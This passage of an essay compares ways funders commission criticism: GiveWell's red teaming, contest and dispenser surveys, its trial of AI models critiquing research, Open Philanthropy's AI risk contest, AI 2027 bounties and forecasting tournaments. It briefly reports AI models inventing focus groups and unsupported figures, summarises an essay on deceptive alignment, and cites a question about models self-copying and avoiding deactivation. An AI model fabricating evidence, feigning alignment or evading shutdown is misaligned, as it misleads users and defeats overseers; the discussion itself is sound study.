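GiveWell's dollar totals depend on its own opinion of how much credit red teaming deserved. If it refused a $10 million grant and gave red teaming 70% of the credit, it counted $7 million. The $34 million is about the full value of the new grants in Chad and a renewed one in Cameroon, so GiveWell seems to have given red teaming nearly all the credit for them. Haber could claim some of that credit, because GiveWell's answer to his essay had also discussed noisy data on deaths and disease. The totals also don't measure whether the money went to better places, and if IHME's figures for Chad were closer to the truth,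 some of it went to worse ones.

The red team also missed signs of publication bias in the main review of vitamin A trials, meaning that journals may have published the encouraging trials and not the others. Someone told GiveWell about this after the team had finished. GiveWell had the team examine only its top charities, so the team did not look at a $65 million water programme that had a larger problem.

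### The water programme and the missing users

GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* describes a grant of up to $64.7 million to the charity Evidence Action for chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell recommended the grant in January 2022. Each dispenser is a tank beside a well or pump, with a valve that people turn to put a dose of chlorine in their container before filling it with water. GiveWell estimated that the whole grant would be about seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It usually funded programmes that were at least eight times as cost-effective, but was also considering some between five and eight times.

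The contest opened eight months later, and Romer and Romer Present's critique of the water model won one of its two first prizes.

GiveWell's *Lookback*, a September 2025 review of the grant, lists several changes to that model since 2022. For example, GiveWell lowered the estimated effect of chlorination on child deaths from 14% to 12% after dropping an unsuitable comparison group from one trial. It also lowered its estimate of how many Kenyans would have treated their water anyway from 22% to 10%, which made the programme look better. These and the other modelling changes roughly cancelled out, and GiveWell credits none of them to a contest entrant.

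The serious error was in the number of people using the dispensers, which came from Evidence Action's own monitoring. About every three months, its staff made unannounced visits to randomly chosen water points. At each one, the volunteer who looked after the dispenser helped list the households that used the water point. The surveyor then picked four of those households at random and tested their stored water for chlorine.

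Researchers at the University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab came across the problem while following up an old trial in Kenya to learn how clean water affects child deaths. GiveWell partly funded the work. In villages where their study overlapped with Evidence Action's programme, they found only about a third as many people drinking chlorinated water as the programme's monitoring implied. The two sets of data came from different times and used different methods, so the comparison suggested a problem but couldn't confirm it.

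Evidence Action then ran its own comparison in 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Independent surveyors tried to visit every household while Evidence Action's staff carried out their normal monitoring. Evidence Action concluded that about 566,000 people in Kenya used the dispensers, 37% below its earlier figure of 898,000. It rounds the difference to 40%. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, later put the gap at about 60%. Evidence Action had warned that the result varied with the data collection method.

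GiveWell provisionally adopted the 40% cut for Kenya and guessed a 25% cut for Uganda and Malawi, where nobody had yet checked. It had already taken off 10% in 2022 in case the monitoring overstated use, so its estimate of users fell by only about 20%. Its estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness dropped from about seven times that of cash transfers to five times.

In 2025 GiveWell paid $926,000 for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, which also covered in-line chlorination. The surveyors found fewer than 2 million people using the dispensers, where GiveWell had estimated 5 million. They visited every household and also repeated Evidence Action's usual method, so that GiveWell could tell a fault in the method from a fault in how the charity's staff had applied it. GiveWell estimated that a renewal would do about twice as much good as giving the same money as cash, and declined to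 fund it, as it explains in its *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026.

The surveys changed Evidence Action's decisions too. In *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, the charity announced that it would close all of its roughly 16,200 dispensers in Malawi and keep 55% of those in Uganda, over a two-year transition. It requires a programme to prevent the loss of a year of healthy life for $690 or less. Doing so now cost $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the part of Uganda that it kept. Hundreds of thousands of people will lose their dispensers unless governments or communities take them over.

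### The surveys or the higher bar?

GiveWell also raised its funding bar over these years because it had less money than it had expected for the opportunities available. By September 2025, the bar had risen to about ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, although GiveWell judged the water renewal against a bar of eight times.

GiveWell decided in August 2024 not to renew its funding in Kenya, several months before Evidence Action's survey. GiveWell says the higher bar was the main reason, though the Chicago researchers had already shared their worrying data by August. It had estimated the Kenyan part at only about four times cash from the start, and had paid for it partly because the office in Kenya supported the other two countries.

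The surveys mattered much more in Uganda and Malawi. If a programme's benefits are proportional to its users, and the surveys found about a third as many users as before, a renewal twice as good as cash would have looked about six times as good as cash on the old figures. In 2022 GiveWell would have considered a programme at six times cash but not one at twice cash, while with a bar of eight times cash it would fund neither.

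The survey results were therefore enough to end the funding under either standard. The higher bar might have been enough without the surveys, though this is less certain. GiveWell's 2022 estimate for Malawi alone was eight to nine times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, so GiveWell might have kept funding the best areas. The calculation is rough because the figures for disease and costs had also changed.

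The surveys were probably well worth their $926,000 cost. That money would have done as much good as $7.4 million in cash if it had gone to a programme eight times as effective as cash. Moving a dollar to such a programme from one twice as effective as cash gains the equivalent of $6 in cash, so the surveys paid for themselves if they redirected more than about $1.2 million (7.4 / 6). It is unclear how large the renewal would have been, but the programme had cost $28.5 million in 2022 and 2023.

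### Could a desk critic have found the fault?

A critic working only from documents could have found reasons for suspicion. GiveWell published its page about the grant in October 2022, while the contest was still open. It wrote there that the user numbers came from the charity's own data, which it called strong. GiveWell had also received the monitoring protocols that year. In the podcast, GiveWell's Crossett conceded that the protocols gave it enough information to be more sceptical.

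She described five or six small biases that together roughly tripled the apparent number of users. Surveyors judged the chlorine level by matching the pink of a water sample to a colour wheel, which looks different against the sky than against trees. About 40% of the positive readings in the independent survey were at the faintest shade on the wheel. When Evidence Action started requiring photographs of the tests, its measured rate of chlorination fell by 20 percentage points. Its staff also seem to have visited too many keen users, since 66% of the households it monitored said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey.

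A critic could easily have dismissed each of these weaknesses on its own, but small biases multiply. If six biases each inflate a count by 20%, the total is almost three times too high (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). Nobody could have worked out the actual size of each bias from a protocol. Even GiveWell's staff, who had seen the Kenyan results and knew the programme well, guessed a 25% shortfall in Uganda and Malawi when the true figure was around two thirds.

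GiveWell regularly scores its forecasts, but this did not reveal the problem either. In 2022 it gave a 70% chance that dispenser use in new areas would be close to use in the old ones. It later marked this forecast as correct, based on the same faulty monitoring.

A critic working from a desk could therefore have recommended a survey but could not have substituted for one. The contest was a poor place to make that recommendation, because an entrant who suggested checking the colour wheels would have had no new number to put in the model. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, now says it was a mistake not to pay for such a cheap check earlier. All of GiveWell's recent water grants include outside surveys.

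### Asking AI for criticism

GiveWell lacked the resources to scrutinise every programme as closely as its top charities, so from May to September 2025 it tried using AI models to criticise its research. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), staff first had ChatGPT summarise the academic literature in 15 to 20 pages. They gave the summary to a model along with GiveWell's published report and some internal documents. They then prompted the model to generate 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the report already covered them, estimate how much each mattered and return the best 15.

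Staff tried this on six areas with Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT's criticisms the most consistently useful. They judged about 15% of the criticisms worth pursuing. Most of the rest were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. By December GiveWell's impression was that the useful share had risen to about 30%, but it had not repeated the test systematically.

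Across the six areas, researchers kept 17 criticisms, of which only six were new to them. One was that programmes for malnourished children weigh them when they arrive, usually at their worst, and again when they leave, although some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. Another was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and that none of the trials on child deaths took place in a year of severe flooding. The other 11 were problems that GiveWell already knew about but had left out of the documents it supplied, which suggested that the models could find real faults.

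The models were much worse with evidence and numbers. One cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, which never took place, as evidence for a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems. The models also gave figures without any solid basis, such as a claim that a fault could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15% to 25%, perhaps because they could not work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets. If entrants relied on these tools, a contest that asked for changes of 10% or more would attract many such figures, and someone would have to check them all.

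Staff kept four criticisms about water, none of which concerned the count of dispenser users. GiveWell already knew about the discrepancy in Kenya by then, so staff may have left out a criticism that repeated it.

Each run took about 75 minutes of staff time, most of it spent reading the output. If 15% of 15 criticisms are useful, each useful one takes about half an hour of staff time. GiveWell did not expect the criticisms to change its grants much, and thought the method would help most with subjects it had not yet studied in depth.

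GiveWell also invited outsiders to try better methods on its published work, without offering a prize. Todd argued in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that the fault lay in how GiveWell had arranged the work, and built a system that divided it among several AI agents. The first phase cost about $30 in model fees. A reader asked whether GiveWell's published findings could have leaked into the analysis, which would make the system look better than it was. GiveWell replied that it had since built a multi-agent system that performed better than its first attempt. A fair comparison would use a subject on which GiveWell had published no criticisms, and GiveWell's researchers would judge the results without knowing which system had produced them.

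### Cost, access and money moved

| Route | Main cost | Information available to critics | Documented effect on grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 contest | $99,500 in prizes, plus staff time to read entries | Published models and reports | None traced to an entry |
| 2023 red teaming | About 40 working weeks, plus help from colleagues and experts | Internal research and the staff who did it | About $37m added and $20m prevented, by GiveWell's estimate |
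| Water surveys in Uganda and Malawi | $926,000 | New data from households | No renewal; amount unclear |
| 2025 AI red teaming | About 75 minutes of staff time per run | Published reports and some internal documents | None reported |

Internal access explains only part of the difference. The most valuable discovery of the 2023 red teaming came from comparing published estimates from IHME and the United Nations, which an outsider could also have done. But GiveWell's staff knew which large grants were coming up, and GiveWell paid them to work on a charity for two full weeks, while contest entrants had to do the work first and hope for a prize.

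The staff who accepted a criticism could also follow it through to a grant and record the result. GiveWell never published a similar account of what happened to the 100 suggestions it logged from the contest, so the table probably makes the contest look worse than it was. GiveWell also decided how much credit red teaming deserved, and it had an obvious interest in showing the exercise was worthwhile. The water surveys are better evidence because independent surveyors collected the data, even though GiveWell still chose the bar and made the final estimate.

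GiveWell's choice of targets matters as much as its scoring. It picked the top charities for red teaming because so much money depended on them, and it chose subjects for the AI trial partly based on which teams had time and interest. The contest directed critics to the water model, but the first strong evidence of the missing users came from researchers who had gone to Kenya to study child deaths.

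## AI risk contests judged by a panel

GiveWell could settle its argument about chlorine dispensers by paying surveyors to count the people who used them. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had nothing similar to count when it ran its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. Its staff scored the essays partly on how much each one had changed their minds.

### Rules and judges

The contest ran from 9 March to 31 May 2023. Entrants wrote about either the arrival of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe from it. Almost any adult could enter where local law allowed, except Open Philanthropy's staff and their families. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) asked for at least 500 words in English and evidence that the entrant had read the relevant academic literature. The rules also banned AI-written essays and, like GiveWell's rules, anything that harmed the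 sponsor's reputation.

Essays published as early as 23 September 2022 were eligible. Open Philanthropy hoped this would attract work that people had begun for a much larger prize from another grant-maker, the Future Fund, which never awarded it.

One or two judges first screened the entries without knowing who had written them. Up to four then picked at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. The judges were employees and contractors who knew the debate about AI risk. Some worked on global health rather than long-term risks, so the panel included people whose jobs did not depend on the answer.

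Judges gave each essay two marks from 0 to 10, one for changing their beliefs and one for clarifying the concepts involved. The total was:

score = 0.67 × change in beliefs + 0.33 × clarity

An essay that scored 4 for changing beliefs and 9 for clarity would get 5.65 overall. It would beat an essay that scored 6 and 4, which would get 5.34, even though the second essay did more to change the judges' minds. A prize is therefore weak evidence that the panel changed its views.

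The panelists also disagreed widely before reading any entries. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI at about 5% to 50%. An argument that was new to the judge who put catastrophe at 50% might already have been the reason another judge put it at 5%.

### The six winners

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions. Two essays won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each. The prizes averaged about $1,670 per submission, although 129 submissions won nothing. One winner wrote about when AGI will arrive and the other five about how dangerous it will be.

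The essay on timing, *AGI and the EMH* by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, won a first prize. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The essay argued that investors would save less now if they expected AI to make everyone much richer, and would see little point in saving if they expected it to kill everyone. Either belief should raise long-term interest rates. Those rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither outcome within 30 years.

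The reasoning follows a standard formula in economics. Let r be the interest rate after inflation, ρ people's impatience, g the growth they expect in their spending, and θ how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer:

r = ρ + θg

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, the rate would be 11%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would raise the rate by about five points, because the risk has the same effect as extra impatience. The argument depends on investors having considered AGI and judged it correctly. If they are wrong, the essay shows only that someone who expects AGI soon could make money by betting on higher rates.

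Quintin Pope won the other first prize for criticising an analogy with human evolution. Human abilities leapt ahead, and some writers fear a "sharp left turn" in which AI's abilities do the same and its safety training fails to keep up. Pope argued that the human leap came when people began to use culture to pass on what they had learned, which evolution could not do. AI training already passes on huge amounts of human knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect the same leap.

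David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment at under 1% by default. In deceptive alignment, an AI with its own aims pretends to share its developers' aims until they release it. For this to happen, the AI would have to acquire long-term goals and realise that it was in training before it understood what its developers wanted. Wheaton thought the AI would probably understand what they wanted first, and that training would then steer it towards their aims.

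Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe because it has less reason to seize power than AI that pursues a goal by whatever means work. This reduces the risk only if developers stick to imitation.

Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find a sensible starting estimate before considering any argument specific to AI. The method is to collect past events that resemble the arrival of AGI in some respect and count how often they ended in catastrophe or a takeover. Its weakness is that the estimate depends largely on which events are considered similar enough, and people can disagree about that.

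Alex Bates studied what happens when forecasters multiply several uncertain probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and the chance of each is either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The average for each is 50%, so the overall risk is 12.5% (0.5³). But in one combination out of eight the risk is 73%, and in the other seven it is about 8% or less. Most of the overall risk comes from that one combination, which the average doesn't show. The overall risk is still 12.5%, so the calculation is a better argument for finding out which combination is real than for worrying less.

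### What the funder said about the effect

Schukraft attached several caveats to the results. The judges did not endorse every conclusion, and often found some of an essay's arguments much more convincing than others. They liked some entries for clearly stating a conclusion that the judges themselves rejected. A different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

One reader of the announcement asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI risk, since the winning essays pointed that way. Schukraft answered that the staff's opinions varied, and that he would not interpret the entries as collectively moving even the judges' views "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, because the contest had asked for challenges to the staff's views.

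Another reader then asked whether any essay had changed any panellist's mind, and how. Schukraft does not seem to have answered publicly. A third was upset because the list of winners made the funder seem to be losing interest just when the problem had become most urgent. Schukraft's comment suggests that this reader had misread the prizes, but the announcement gave readers little besides the list of winners to judge by.

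Open Philanthropy does not appear to have credited any of the 135 entries in a later grant, report or published probability. Schukraft called a forecasting tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and that tournament received a $75,000 award outside the contest.

Outsiders cannot trace any grant to an entry in GiveWell's contest either, but GiveWell tracked the suggestions it received and kept a public changelog. A similar record for the AI contest could have fit on one page, with the panel's probabilities before and after the contest and a sentence on each winner naming the argument the judges found useful.

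### Why the record is so thin

The simplest explanation is that the essays had little effect. Schukraft ran the contest and was in a good position to know. But his comment was about the judges as a group, so one judge could still have changed a great deal. It also didn't cover colleagues who approved grants but sat on no panel.

Open Philanthropy may instead have changed its views without publishing the change. The judges had scored every finalist on how far it changed their beliefs, so Open Philanthropy had the numbers it needed to report a change. It had also published the panel's range of probabilities before the judging, and could have asked the same questions again afterwards and published the new range without naming anyone. But it had reason to hesitate, because grant applicants study a funder's stated opinions for hints about what it will fund, and Schukraft was already worried that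 researchers would treat the winning topics as a guide.

A third possibility is that the essays did affect decisions, but too diffusely to trace. Suppose the value of a grant for AI safety is proportional to the chance of catastrophe, and a judge lowers that chance from 20% to 18%. The value of every such grant falls by 10%, which is the size of change GiveWell sought in its contest. GiveWell would enter the new estimate in a spreadsheet and compare the result with its funding bar. Open Philanthropy published no comparable spreadsheet for its AI grants, and it would probably still make most of them after such a cut. The effects of changes in timelines are even harder to trace, because a later date for AGI weakens the case for urgent projects but strengthens the case for training students.

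A small effect is the most likely of the three, since the organiser said so. But it does not explain why Open Philanthropy published so little, because an organisation can report a small change, as GiveWell did for deworming, or report that nothing changed. Publishing so little was therefore at least partly a choice, and outsiders cannot tell whether all six essays were useless or one of them redirected millions of dollars.

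### The case for a contest that changes no decision

A funder could reasonably pay $225,000 for clearer arguments. People who disagree about AI risk often talk past each other, and an essay that isolates one claim gives them something definite to dispute. The contest rewarded this directly by marking essays for clarity, so judges might value a clear argument for a risk below 1%, for example, even if they rejected that conclusion.

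Prizes can also attract people from other fields. The essay on interest rates applied macroeconomics to a question that AI researchers had mostly discussed among themselves. But Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published how many entrants were new to the subject or how many stayed with it. Cohen later updated his essay with Marcus Hutter, but Cohen already worked in the field.

The contest may be only partly responsible for the essays. Its rules allowed work published up to five months before it opened, so some authors might have written the same thing without a prize. Entrants who lost also put work into their entries. If the average entry took a week, all the entries together took more than two and a half years of work.

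The public record of objections is probably the most lasting benefit. Open Philanthropy encouraged but did not require entrants to post their essays on public forums, where others could answer them. One reader had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay long before it won. He still stood by it and could not tell what the judges had seen in the essay. He expected most of the effort by entrants and judges to be wasted, because nobody outside knew which arguments had persuaded the judges. Publishing a short explanation for each prize would have addressed his complaint.

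### Bounties on AI 2027

*AI 2027* came with a narrower offer. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, wrote it, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it more readable. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

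AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers $100 for finding an error in the work, and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. A high-quality alternative scenario earns $2,500. The authors decide all three awards, so they judge criticism of their own work, as Ruben Arslan does with his papers.

AI Futures Project also invited critics to bet against it. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists two confirmed bets. Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if the scenario proves as accurate by April 2028 as an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. This is a good bet for Kulveit only if he is at least 89% sure (800/900) that the scenario will be less accurate,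 so outsiders can judge the strength of his disagreement better from the bet than from an essay.

The bounty programme has paid at least two people. The blogger titotal and Peter Johnson, who had criticised the timelines model on Reddit and LessWrong, each received $500. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) says titotal was paid for pointing out bugs and mistakes. There seems to be no public record of anyone receiving the $2,500. titotal also wrote an alternative scenario, "Slopworld", which the authors praised without saying whether they had paid for it.

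### titotal and the timelines model

titotal is a computational physicist who at first meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. The scenario kept spreading, so he read the code. His article, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), came out in June. He gives the spread of the scenario as his reason for writing it, so the bounty may have rewarded the critique without prompting it, much as GiveWell paid the Happier Lives Institute afterwards.

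He mainly criticised a forecast of when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast starts from the 80% time horizon, a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes four times out of five. The forecast put it at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed that it would double in the next 4.5 months.

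One version of the model keeps the doubling time constant. In another, called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If T is the first doubling time, n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work. That is roughly 1,000 times 15 minutes, so getting there from 15 minutes takes about ten doublings. At a constant rate, ten doublings take 45 months. In the superexponential version they take 29 months, before the model adds any speed-up from AI helping with research.

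As n grows, the total approaches but never exceeds 10T, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months whatever its starting value. Johnson demonstrated the problem by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median forecast was still 2035.

AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a much weaker AI would be at an earlier and slower point on the same curve. That is a fair defence of the curve as a description of AI in 2025, but it doesn't show that the curve is the right one. titotal pointed out that many curves fit METR's data, and that a recent acceleration could be temporary.

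The clearest error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimated that it multiplied the pace by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway between the two, the code used the geometric mean of these figures:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

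The program therefore ran research far too fast in the middle years. titotal found the symptom by running the model backwards, which gave multipliers below 1 for past years, as if early AI had slowed researchers down. This contradicted the authors' own estimates. Fixing this bug alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

### What the authors changed

| Criticism | Response | Result |
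|---|---|---|
| The code speeds up research too early | Agreed that it was a bug | Median nine months later |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Agreed, with an apology | New graph and explanation |
| An argument about shorter release delays points the wrong way | Agreed | Lifland promised to remove it |
| The forecast looks more rigorous than it is | Partly agreed | A disclaimer about intuitive judgement |
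| The model gives superexponential growth too much weight | Disagreed | Authors now want more than the original 45% |

Together, the fixes suggested by titotal and Johnson, plus a few small ones from the authors, moved the median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The 27-month shift can't be divided exactly between the critics, but Johnson probably deserves a good share of the credit, because Lifland posted a revised model on 8 June, after a long conversation with Johnson and before titotal's article appeared.

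These revisions are documented, the critics are named, and the effect was calculated. Nobody could check the forecast itself in 2025, but anyone could run the program and compare its output with the authors' stated beliefs. Open Philanthropy's panel had no such program for entrants to run.

The revisions did not settle the larger disagreement. titotal thought the model too poorly supported to guide decisions, and its authors replied that the alternative was guessing without a model. The authors became more confident in superexponential growth. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that a horizon that only doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. titotal doubted that long tasks get easier to master in this way, partly because AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones. The corrected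 superexponential curve fits METR's past data better than the original did, but the authors called that largely luck, since they had not tested it before publishing.

It is also hard to find a decision that the criticism changed. The authors kept the scenario's dates and, in November 2025, added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. AI Futures Project says his median was 2028 from the start. Neither attributes the 2028 median to titotal's criticism.

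A new model, which AI Futures Project released on 31 December 2025, used some of titotal's points. About three months later, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The milestone and the model were both different, so the two shifts are not directly comparable. But new evidence had brought the forecast forward by more than a year in one quarter, and fixing the old code could not show that the later date this produced was right.

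## Ways to check claims that cannot yet be tested

The *AI 2027* forecast is one of many claims about AI that nobody can check yet. A claim can be hard to check for four common reasons, and all four often apply to claims about AI risk.

The event may lie in the future, as with Open Philanthropy's question about AGI by 2043.

The event may also happen only once. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when she gave rain a 10% chance. Nobody can build such a record for human extinction, however long they wait.

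People may disagree about the terms, such as what counts as AGI or, in curl's case, what counts as a vulnerability.

The evidence may also be private. AI companies run tests that they don't publish, and ERROR could not check papers whose authors had lost or withheld their data. Unlike the other obstacles, this is one that a single organisation can often remove, by letting outsiders see its evidence.

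When a direct test like GiveWell's water surveys is not yet possible, people have tried scoring forecasters on questions that will be answered sooner, looking for near-term events that would change someone's mind, and betting on a debate in front of judges.

### Forecasts with earlier answers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

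In 2024 the Institute published a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Neither group persuaded the other much.

Open Philanthropy's contest judges had started with estimates of 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrives. The tournament asked a different question, but forecasters with a reputation for accuracy gave far lower estimates, which is presumably why Schukraft called it the best recent challenge to the funder's views. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's later research, but the grants were not a response to the published results, which the Institute released in July 2023.

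By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned well-known AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (reading long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

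| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they are not independent, because faster progress in language models could explain all of them. For the Olympiad result alone, the experts' probability was higher than the superforecasters', but less than four times as high.

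Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would improve their scores only when progress is in fact rapid. This possibility makes their AI scores weaker evidence of good judgement.

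Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The accuracy score mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen and bioweapons, so this doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to AI risk. But it weakens the tournament as a challenge to Open Philanthropy, because the superforecasters' low estimates carried weight largely because of their track record, and on these questions they were no more accurate than the experts. The experts were less wrong about mathematics tests, but that is also little reason to trust their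 estimates of extinction risk.

Even perfect scores on near-term questions could not show whether the risk of human extinction is 0.38% or 3%. Across 100 separate worlds, the chance of at least one extinction would be about 95% if the risk in each were 3%, and about 32% if it were 0.38%. In our one world, humanity will probably survive under either estimate, so its survival would be only weak evidence for the lower one.

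More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One resolves yes only if the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a person avoids an argument about the definition of AGI, but it makes the answer depend on Bostrom's opinion.

### Searching for the question that divides two sides

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 people who were much more concerned, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants earned an hourly wage whatever they concluded, so the study was closer to a commissioned review than to a contest.

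Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

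Misunderstanding is probably not the main reason the two sides disagreed, because by the end each could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues add that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four promising ones. For each question, they estimated how likely the event it described was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

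The question that most narrowed the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR is the organisation whose time horizons *AI 2027* relied on. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated the question's effect with two participants they called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
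|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the study combined into about 22%. The gap they should expect after the answer is known is therefore:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

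That is only about one point smaller than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, slightly more than these rounded figures give. The narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried. A positive finding would widen the gap, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake.

The effect is so small partly for a mathematical reason. Yael's 22.9% is already an average of what she would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The same is true of Blake's estimate. If they had both given the finding the same chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. A question can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides give its answers different probabilities.

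An ideal crux is a question on which people disagree about what will happen but agree about what each outcome would imply. In an example invented by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they should nearly agree about the risk.

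The real participants differed from Alice and Bob. On one question about AI coding, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance and the median sceptic 70%. Learning whether US growth would average 4% or more until 2030 would not have changed the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group.

Each side was also most interested in whether people like themselves would change their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would have fallen to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not have changed.

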